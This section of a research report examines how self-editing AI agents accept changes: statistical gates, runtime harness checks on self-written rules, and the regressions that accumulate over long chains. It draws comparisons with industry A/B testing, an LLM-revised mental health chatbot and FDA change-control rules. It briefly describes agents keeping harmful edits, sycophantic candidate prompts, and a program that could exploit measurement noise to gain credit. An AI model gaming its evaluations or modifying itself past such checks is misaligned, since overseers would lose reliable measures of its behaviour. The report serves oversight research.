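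Even if all ten acceptances were correct, the false share could still be as high as 26%. The planted gains were also very large. With a stake of one half and a test level of 0.05, a candidate needs at least eight more wins than losses to be accepted. If each comparison uses each of the 40 problems at most once, that is a measured gain of at least 20 points, so an edit worth one or two points has practically no chance of passing. In a milder version, where removing the instruction was worth about 18 points, the betting test gained 14 points on average. The lenient rule gained all 18, but 17% of its acceptances were harmful.

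### Whether a long run needs a correction

ZayxShawn concludes that correcting across rounds is unnecessary because the test limits the error for each candidate separately. The rule that controlled the false discovery rate did worse in the experiments. At a level of 0.01 it missed the planted improvement, and with only 20 development problems it gained 41 points instead of 57.

These failures show that a correction can reject even good candidates when data is extremely scarce. With 20 problems and a stake of one half, 20 straight wins raise a gambler's wealth from 1 to only about 3,300, so no candidate, however good, could pass a betting test at a level stricter than about 1 in 3,300. An agent with a gain of 57 points would not face that obstacle if it had a few hundred problems.

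The results don't show that an uncorrected rule is safe over a long run. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the lenient rule used 2,080 problem evaluations per run and at least 40 per candidate, so each run tested at most 52 candidates. If all 52 were useless and each independently passed 5% of the time, the agent would accept an average of 2.6 per run, and at least one in 93% of runs.

The observed rate was much lower. In the nine runs without a planted improvement, the betting test accepted two changes, and the published averages imply that the audit labelled both false. If those runs were as long as the others, they included at most 468 tests, so the error rate was at least four per 1,000. An estimate from two errors is crude, but at that rate an agent would make dozens of false acceptances in 10,000 tests.

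Even the 5% limit per candidate depends on conditional validity, which can fail here because the agent judged all its candidates on the same 40 problems. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover this reuse and treats its effect as an empirical question.

The experiment is a weak test of this assumption. The rule almost never accepted anything, so the proposer could learn little about the development problems from the rule's decisions, and it had at most a few dozen rounds to exploit what it learned. Letting a proposer see which problems failed, over thousands of rounds, would be a much stronger test.

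### Fixing some tasks and breaking others

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a similar rule on larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-flash and GLM-5.2. Their agents edit a skill document, which contains instructions for approaching tasks and using tools. Under the usual rule, which accepts any edit that raises the validation score, accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks the agent had already solved, depending on the model and benchmark.

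One rule for accepting edits counts the tasks an edit fixes and the tasks it breaks. An edit that fixes five tasks and breaks three has a net gain of two, but the rule rejects it because, if fixes and breaks were equally likely, at least five of the eight changes would be fixes 36% of the time. All eight would be fixes only once in 256 times. The rule can also count a broken task more heavily than a fixed one, and it caps the share of previously solved tasks an edit may break.

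The share of broken tasks fell in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, often to zero. This drop is partly expected, because the rule uses the same measure to reject edits. Final scores are better evidence, and they were higher in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. Wang and colleagues state that they don't control the error rate over a whole run, because they reuse the validation set at every step.

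Across 18 runs in *VERSE* (2026), a study of agents that improve the software around a language model, edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134. Some of the breakage is probably noise, since an agent whose answers vary will fail a few previously solved tasks when it is rerun without any edit. A split this close to even could arise if the edits had no effect on average.

The editing agent also cannot reliably predict which tasks its edits will break. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a language model predicted which of 89 tasks its next edit would fix and which it might break. It foresaw 51% of the fixes but only 11% of the breakages; random guessing would have foreseen 5% of the breakages.

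### Rules that repair one failure and cause another

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write rules for themselves after a failure. The harness, the software that runs the language model and supplies its tools and instructions, controls whether a rule becomes permanent. The agents used four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on tasks involving office applications, command lines and customer service.

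Where possible, the harness replays up to three sessions that failed in the same way and up to two protected cases, in which some aspect of the agent's behaviour was good. A new rule must improve at least one of the failed sessions by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no measure in any replayed session may fall by that much.

Over 16 runs, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the harness kept 1,244. Of the rejections, 383 were due to replay. In 211 of these (55%), the rule had helped with the failure it targeted but damaged protected behaviour. Another 420 rules passed the same replays, so 631 rules improved their target, and a third of them did detectable damage elsewhere. An agent that checked only whether an edit fixed its target problem would have kept all 631.

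The true share could be higher or lower. If a rule damages 5% of previously good sessions, two randomly chosen sessions will reveal the damage only about 10% of the time. But the harness checks several measures in each of up to five sessions, and it rejects a harmless rule if any of them drops by chance. Tayebati and colleagues didn't measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict.

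When the harness can't use replay, it adopts a rule provisionally and checks whether the failure recurs in the next three sessions. This check includes no protected cases. In the four command-line runs, where replay was never possible, the harness rejected nothing.

Agents with the harness scored higher on average than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues never ran an agent that kept every rule it wrote, so these comparisons can't separate the benefit of testing rules from the benefit of having them.

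On the office tasks, the agent using GPT-5.6 Luna got worse relative to its counterpart without rules as its own rules accumulated. It started 0.017 ahead and finished 0.016 behind, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. Every rule it kept had passed the checks. The trend has a p-value of 0.02, but Tayebati and colleagues could track five agents in this way, and five independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 10% of the time by chance alone. Three of the five agents improved relative to their counterparts over time. The decline therefore suggests that accumulating rules may do harm, but doesn't show that this usually happens.

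### Why changes can do harm together

Interactions don't have to defeat a chain of separate tests. If the agent compares each candidate with the current incumbent, including every earlier change, the true effects simply add up:

U(last version) − U(first version) = μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₙ.

The effect of the tenth change includes its interactions with the nine before it. If every effect μ is positive, true performance rises, however strongly the changes affect one another. This holds only if the test measures overall performance, which real tests often don't.

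An agent may test several changes in parallel against its current version and then adopt all that pass. Suppose one new rule requires a customer-service agent to confirm every refund with the customer, and another requires it to finish each request without further questions. Either might help alone, but they contradict each other. Seventy rules form 2,415 pairs, too many for an agent to test separately.

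A test on a few selected sessions can also miss a conflict that appears in other sessions. If a test allows small losses, or is too noisy to detect them, each change can do a little harm and still pass. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reviews an experiment in which a model had to choose the right skill from a library. The model chose correctly 92% of the time with 64 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. Between 64 and 128 skills, each added skill lowered accuracy by an average of about 0.2 percentage points, far too little for an ordinary test to detect. Organising the skills into a hierarchy delayed the decline.

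The clearest case of accumulated harm is in *HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team. Its acceptance rule is supposed to block edits that break solved tasks, but it counts a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. If a task's success rate per attempt falls from 90% to 70%, the chance that it counts as solved falls only from 99% to 91%. On 103 research tasks with GPT-5.4, performance peaked at 73.8% in the fourth round and fell to 49.5% by the fifteenth, a loss of about 25 tasks, or just over two per round.

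In another run, an agent for telephone support added a reminder to its own instructions in each of five consecutive rounds. Compliance with the company's rules rose from 89.5% to 100% and then slipped to 94.7%. A sixth reminder cut it to 80.7% because the reminders had begun to conflict. A reviewing program had noted that the first five edits were all of the same kind, but it still approved the sixth. Performance recovered once a structural change replaced the reminders.

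### Retesting the whole system

An agent can detect small losses that have added up by periodically comparing its current version with a much older one on a broad set of tasks. For example, if each of 50 accepted changes lowers the agent's success rate by 0.2 percentage points, the combined loss is 10 points. If two successive versions have different outcomes on 10% of tasks, a test at the 0.05 level needs about 214,000 tasks to have a 90% chance of detecting the loss from one change. The same test needs only about 250 tasks to have that chance of detecting the combined loss, even if the old and new versions have different outcomes on 30% of tasks.

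The research agent in *HarnessX* ran every task in every round, so comparing later versions with the fourth would have needed no extra data. Returning to the fourth would have recovered most or all of the 24 points.

Tayebati and colleagues included a retest of the whole rule set, but it couldn't catch the decline they observed. They replayed only sessions that had once gone wrong and looked for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single session, whereas the decline was a much smaller average loss spread over many tasks. If the agent was struggling to find the right rule among 70, replaying an old session might not recreate the problem either. A useful retest needs to compare average performance on a representative sample of current tasks.

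A retest doesn't identify the cause. If one change out of 50 did the damage, the agent can find it in about six comparisons by repeatedly halving the range of versions. If the damage came from many small losses, the agent may have to restore the old version and reintroduce the changes in groups. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a failure may also come from interactions between accepted edits. Retests can also raise false alarms, so an agent that acts on them has to limit that error rate too.

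*HarnessX* tries to avoid conflicts by keeping several variants of the agent and sending each task to the variant with the best record on it. The system reached 87.4% with no decline and used a quarter fewer tokens. However, the evaluation used the tasks the system had learned from, and choosing variants by their past record on a task may not help with new tasks.

### An error budget that was too slow to use

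Sengupta's system combines statistically controlled acceptance with an agent that repairs real software. The agent can change the instructions, tools and working limits around its language model, but not the model itself. A gate tests each edit using a share of a fixed error budget.

To account for edits that change the agent's own tasks, the gate lowers the estimated gain by the measured shift in the distribution of rewards, multiplied by a constant for how strongly the agent's behaviour affects its environment. The designer must choose this constant, and Sengupta knows of no guaranteed way to estimate it during a run. If it is too small, the gate may accept harmful edits more often than the budget allows.

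Sengupta conjectures that the limit on total risk holds despite both this shift and the agent's control over which edits it proposes. The theorem by Wu and colleagues covers the agent's control over its proposals if every test uses fresh data, but it does not cover the shift. Sengupta's proposed guarantee against forgetting earlier tasks is also a conjecture.

The live experiments used 52 bug-fixing tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Sengupta left the gate out of the full system because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for all the other controllers combined. The other parts raised the number of solved tasks from 29 to 34 with GPT-5.5 and from 24 to 28 with GLM 5.2, but these gains provide no evidence about the gate.

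A separate run switched on only the gate, which accepted no edits. That run solved 36 tasks, more than any other configuration with GPT-5.5. Sengupta attributes the result to luck, since the agent had not changed. Two runs of effectively the same agent thus solved 29 and 36 tasks, a difference of 13 percentage points. An agent that kept any change with a higher score could easily have adopted a useless edit because of a difference that large. The difference is also larger than the gains credited to the full system, each of which rests on a single pair of runs.

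*Scientific CI/CD for Self-Modifying Discovery Agents* describes a gate that also spends an error budget. In streams of 200 proposed edits, 6.1% of the changes accepted by naive repeated testing were harmful, compared with 0.008% of those accepted by the gate. Even one harmful change would exceed 0.008% unless the gate had accepted at least 12,500 changes, many more than experiments with live agents have produced. The 0.008% figure also doesn't count the improvements the gate rejected.

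### Regressions in long coding projects

Experiments with coding agents provide more data on chains of changes, because programmers' tests can show whether each change broke something that used to work. The agents in these experiments edit other people's software, but an agent that rewrites its own code faces much the same task.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten current agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, drawn from 140 real projects. Each request built on the code the agent had left after the previous one. The agent decided when its work was finished and never saw the tests used to grade it, so its own judgement served as the acceptance rule.

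Depending on the model, 23–43% of attempts broke something that had worked before. About 3–6% of requests introduced a failure, and this rate didn't fall as the chain went on. If each request independently had a 3% chance of introducing a failure, 54% of 20-request chains would have no failures. At 6%, 29% would have none. The observed share of chains without failures ranged from 56% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 28% for Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 3–6% failure rates, between 5% and 0.2% of 100-request chains would have no failures.

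The errors also affected later work. The agents eventually fixed only 14–33% of the tests that failed, and requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code. Part of that difference arises because hard requests tend to cluster, but the agents still failed the same requests 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the original developers' code.

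When Cuadron and Gupta made sure that all earlier work was correct, agents built on their own code almost as well as on human code. Undetected mistakes therefore caused most of the harm. A single message after each failed request, stating only that verification had failed, raised the share of chains whose final code passed every test from 51% to 59%. But the repairs sometimes broke working code, and the share of chains with a regression rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Having a second model review the code would not reliably catch these mistakes, since models judged finished code correctly only 53% of the time.

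Earlier benchmarks showed similar problems. In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models develop 100 codebases over up to 20 rounds. Most models caused regressions, meaning they broke a working test, in more than three-quarters of the projects. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided regressions in more than half. Regressions became more frequent over time for 12 of the 20 models and smaller for 11, but splits this close to even may be due to chance.

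In *EvoCode-Bench*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 agents on 26 projects with changing requirements. By the fifth round, the pass rate was less than half its first-round level. Most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher when each round started from a correct reference version instead of their own earlier work, although the two scores also differ in the number of attempts allowed.

### A few hundred steps at most

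These chains are short compared with the thousands of steps for which false acceptances become a serious problem.

| Experiment | Length of one chain |
|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | about 9 rounds on average |
| *HarnessX* | up to 15 rounds |
| Cuadron and Gupta | 20 requests |
| Chen and colleagues | up to 20 rounds |
| ZayxShawn | at most 52 candidates |
| Tayebati and colleagues | about 144 proposed rules on average |
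| *Scientific CI/CD* | 200 proposals |

*SlopCodeBench* (2026) mentions an experiment with 98 chained milestones, in which pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. But according to Cuadron and Gupta, the benchmark used, SWE-Milestone, consists of seven separate projects with an average of 14 milestones each, so every chain was much shorter than 98 steps.

None of the experiments could directly confirm an error rate low enough for a long chain. If a 5% total risk of false acceptance is divided equally among 10,000 tests, each test may accept a useless candidate at most once in 200,000 tries. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would require testing about 600,000 useless candidates without a single acceptance. At Sengupta's 90 minutes per test, even one chain of 10,000 tests run in sequence would take 20 months.

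People who develop coding agents already make changes much faster than that. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found that projects building the software around these agents merge an average of 13 to 34 changes per day. At that pace, a project reaches its thousandth change in four to eleven weeks.

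## Long chains of accepted changes in deployed systems

Companies were testing and accepting changes to their websites long before anyone experimented with self-editing agents. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows some users the current version of a page and others a changed version, then compares a measure such as the share of users who buy something. If the changed version does significantly better, the company usually releases it to everyone, and later candidates have to beat it. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft alone runs 100,000 A/B tests a year.

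Those tests are spread over many products, so the chain for any one product is much shorter. Airbnb's search team, for example, ran 250 experiments in a year and a half.

### How many shipped changes do nothing

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects estimates of how often tested ideas are real improvements and uses them to calculate the share of statistically significant improvements that are false, with the base-rate arithmetic from the start of this report. In a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level, a change with no effect has a 2.5% chance of being accepted as an improvement.

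| Organisation | Ideas that are real improvements | False share at 80% power | False share at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

These figures are rough because the organisations counted successes in different ways and nobody knows the true rates. The formula also treats every failed idea as having no effect, which overstates the false share because harmful ideas would pass less often. Testing several variants or retrying the same idea raises the false share.

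In a comment on the paper, Kohavi adds that Airbnb's search team used a stricter significance level of 1% and reran any test with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10. At 80% power, the stricter level alone would lower the share of the team's accepted changes that were false positives from 26.4% to about 7%.

*False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman and Van den Bulte, 2022) uses test results rather than reported success rates to estimate what share of significant effects are false. It covers 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform. Using three methods, it estimates that 18–25% of the effects significant at the 5% level were false, as were 28–37% of those significant at the 10% level. These figures include significant declines, which a company wouldn't ship, so the false share among shipped changes may differ.

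Berman and Van den Bulte attribute the high rates mostly to the share of changes with no effect, about 70%, rather than to low power. But power seems to matter too, because if a test at the 5% level never missed a real effect, only about 10% of the changes it accepted would have no effect, even with that 70% share.

Some experimenters also stop a test as soon as the result looks good. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) found that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. This raised the false discovery rate from 33% to 40% in the affected experiments. An e-process would have let them stop early without this increase.

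Accepting a useless change may end the search for a better one, even though the change doesn't directly hurt sales. Berman and colleagues estimate that experimenters who stop looking after a false discovery miss an average improvement of 1.95%. That is larger than about three-quarters of the improvements observed in the tests.

### Why the summed gains are too large

If a company estimates its total progress by adding up the measured gains of every change it shipped, the estimate is usually too high, because a change is more likely to pass when luck has inflated its measured gain. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse.

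In an extreme case, a 2023 marketing study reported that rounding the corners of web elements raised the click-through rate by 55%, based on an experiment with 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the experiment on three websites with about two million users or more each, and measured gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant.

For ordinary tests, the size of the bias follows from the bell curve. Let a be the true gain of a change and s the standard error of its measurement, and suppose the company ships the change if the measured gain exceeds c × s. Luck adds to the company's reported total only when the change passes. Counting zero when it fails, the average contribution of luck is

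s × φ(c − a/s),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. This is always positive, and it is largest for changes whose true gain is right at the threshold.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests, each of one change and with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, and ships every change whose measured gain exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. Nine hundred of the changes have no effect, and the other 100 all have the same true gain.

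| True gain of each good change | Power | True total of shipped changes | Sum of measured gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 points | 80% | 22 points | 30 points |
| 0.10 points | 17% | 1.7 points | 9.5 points |

With well-powered tests, the sum is about a third too high. With weak tests, it is more than five times the truth.

In *Winner's Curse*, Lee and Shen (2018) propose estimating this bias and subtracting it from the sum, a method they developed at Airbnb. The calculation covers every test the company ran, including those that failed, since each could have added a lucky result to the total. The formula requires the true gains, which are unknown. The measured gains are a simple substitute, but they are noisy. In the first row of the table, using them would subtract about 12 points on average when the bias is only 8, leaving an estimate of 18 points for a true total of 22.

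Another approach is to use different data for choosing and measuring. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) presents a method that splits each experiment, picks the winner on one part and measures its gain on another, so that luck in the first part doesn't affect the measured gain.

An Amazon paper, *Overcoming the winner's curse*, instead pulls each measured gain toward the average for all tested changes. If true gains follow a bell curve with mean m and variance v, the corrected gain is

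m + [v/(v + s²)] × (measured gain − m).

The correction keeps most of the gain measured by a precise test and moves the gain measured by a noisy test close to the average. If m and v are right, the sum of the corrected gains has no selection bias, whatever threshold the company uses. If the company overestimates v, it corrects too little.

According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), no single correction is best in every setting. It gives the example of a default that earlier tests have already optimised, so that most new challengers have no effect. A self-improving agent late in its chain would be in a similar position. Values of m and v estimated from its early successes would make later candidates look better than they were.

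### When teams profit from noise

At many companies, the people who propose changes get credit for the gains they measure. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) models how this affects what they test. A product team divides limited resources between running more tests and developing more ambitious ideas. More tests mean fewer users in each, so the results are noisier. If the team gets credit for raw measurements, the noise helps it, because it gets credit for lucky results and doesn't ship the changes with unlucky ones.

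Under further assumptions, Kessler proves that as the cost of running a test approaches zero, the team runs as many tests as it can on the least ambitious ideas. Kessler expects automation and AI to strengthen this incentive. A program that generates its own edits and gets credit for measured gains could behave the same way.

In 2024, Amazon switched the scoring for one part of its customer-facing service from nearly raw gains to gains corrected by the formula above. Kessler compared five-month periods before and after the switch. The number of tests fell by about 15% and the typical standard error fell by over 30%, while the true effects became more varied, which suggests that the ideas being tested were bolder. The service launched fewer than half as many changes, but Kessler estimates that the value of testing rose by about 60%.

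That estimate comes from the model, not from a comparison of users with and without the changes. Amazon changed its launch criteria at the same time, so the new scoring may not explain the whole effect. Another part of the service kept the old scoring. The number of tests rose there too, but the other measures hardly changed, which makes a company-wide cause less likely.

### Checking the whole chain with held-back users

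A company can measure its total progress directly by keeping a small, random group of users on the old version while everyone else receives each accepted change. Comparing the two groups at the end gives the combined effect of all the changes, including their interactions. This estimate avoids the winner's curse because nobody selected the comparison for its result.

Comparing users who received none of the changes with those who received them all can also be more precise than adding up separate estimates. Suppose a company ships 100 changes, each tested on half its users. It then compares 5% of users who received none of the changes with the other 95%, over the same length of time as one test. The standard error of this comparison is about 2.3 times that of a single test, because the split is uneven, while the standard error of a sum of 100 independent estimates is ten times that of a single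 one.

Giorgio Martini, a former manager at LinkedIn, writes that teams often find that the sum of their reported gains is implausibly large or contradicts the observed trend. Datadog, which sells a statistical correction as an alternative to withholding changes from some users, says that the sum almost always overstates the true gain. These are practitioners' general accounts, so they don't establish how large the overstatement usually is.

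Published totals can be hard to interpret for the same reason. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues report that Airbnb's 250 search experiments raised conversion (the share of users who book) by a cumulative 6%, with an average gain of 0.3% per successful experiment. Twenty successes of that size would add up to 6%, and 20 out of 250 matches the 8% success rate in the first table, so the total may be a sum of separate estimates. A total measured against a held-back group would be much stronger evidence.

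Users who are held back miss the improvements, and engineers have to keep the old version running, so companies tend to hold users back for a limited time. Eppo's *Rethinking measuring experimental impact* describes groups at Facebook that rotate every six months. Such a group can show whether the last six months of changes helped, but it isn't enough on its own to compare today's product with the one from five years ago.

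Even a permanent group would test more than the acceptance rule, because people choose which ideas to build and can withdraw a change that causes trouble. An improvement in the product would show that this whole process works, including the repairs. An agent that proposes its own changes and rarely reverses them might do worse with the same rule. Companies also choose which results to publish, and they have less reason to describe a long series of tests that made their product worse.

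### A chatbot that probably improved despite a harmful step

One deployed system comes closer to a self-improving agent, because a group of language-model agents writes the changes. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) describe eight rounds of changes to the instructions of Ash, a mental health chatbot. Their system, also called SAGE, is unrelated to the one by Wang and colleagues. In each round, the agents studied recent conversations and proposed up to three new sets of instructions. Clinicians reviewed the proposals, and the company then tested them on users for about 48 hours.

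The acceptance rule was lenient. Among candidates that passed checks for safety and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily), the company adopted the one with the largest measured gain in next-day retention (the share of users who came back the next day), as long as the gain was above zero. Seven of the eight rounds produced a change, but only two of the seven gains were clearly above zero on their own.

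Multiplying the measured gains gives a total improvement of 29.4%. Zhu and colleagues then corrected each gain with the same kind of formula that Amazon used. They used all 19 candidates to estimate the average effect and how much the effects varied.

| Round | Measured gain | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.91% | 1.63% |
| 2 | 2.45% | 1.48% |
| 3 | no change adopted | 0 |
| 4 | 1.52% | 1.10% |
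| 5 | 5.12% | 2.56% |
| 6 | 1.77% | 1.30% |
| 7 | 3.09% | 1.91% |
| 8 | 6.53% | 2.53% |

The corrected total is 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. A simulation of the selection process gave a similar total of 11.1%. So more than half of the apparent improvement was probably luck.

The same figures show that the total gain can be reliable even though some steps may have done harm. Under the fitted model, each adopted change has between a 4% and a 26% chance of having lowered retention. The expected number of harmful acceptances is therefore about one, and if the steps are independent, the chance of at least one is about two in three. Yet the chance that the combined effect of all seven changes was to lower retention is only about 0.1%. Nobody can tell from the data which step, if any, did harm.

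Zhu and colleagues had no held-back group of users to confirm the total because, they explain, company policy forbids keeping users on instructions the company strongly believes are worse. Retention across the whole app rose by 13.7% over the same period, but they don't treat this as confirmation because the app was also changing in other ways.

Retention is also an imperfect measure of whether the chatbot helps people. In the fourth round, one candidate had acceptable retention, but 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% for the incumbent. The company rejected this candidate only because it measured sycophancy separately. It could have accepted a candidate with a harm it did not measure, and the 13.2% figure would not reflect that harm.

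### Successive updates to medical software

Medical regulators can't rely on companies to notice and withdraw a bad update quickly enough to protect patients. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 proposal, which prompted Feng and colleagues' simulations of approval policies, has since become part of the regulatory system. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, which lets the manufacturer make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

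Under the guidance, a plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. The manufacturer defines in advance the performance an updated version must reach, and may not release a version under the plan if it falls short.

These requirements control each update but don't limit the total probability of error over a series of updates. The risk can therefore add up even if the manufacturer follows the plan perfectly.

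The guidance does address accumulation in another way, by asking the manufacturer to compare the device with each change to the unchanged device and to consider the changes' interactions and combined effect. As in Feng and colleagues' simulations, comparing against the unchanged device can catch a gradual decline but could still let a device lose most of its later improvements.

The law has a similar safeguard for new devices cleared by showing substantial equivalence to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the new one must match the version the agency originally cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan. A decline caused by those changes therefore can't lower the standard for the next device.
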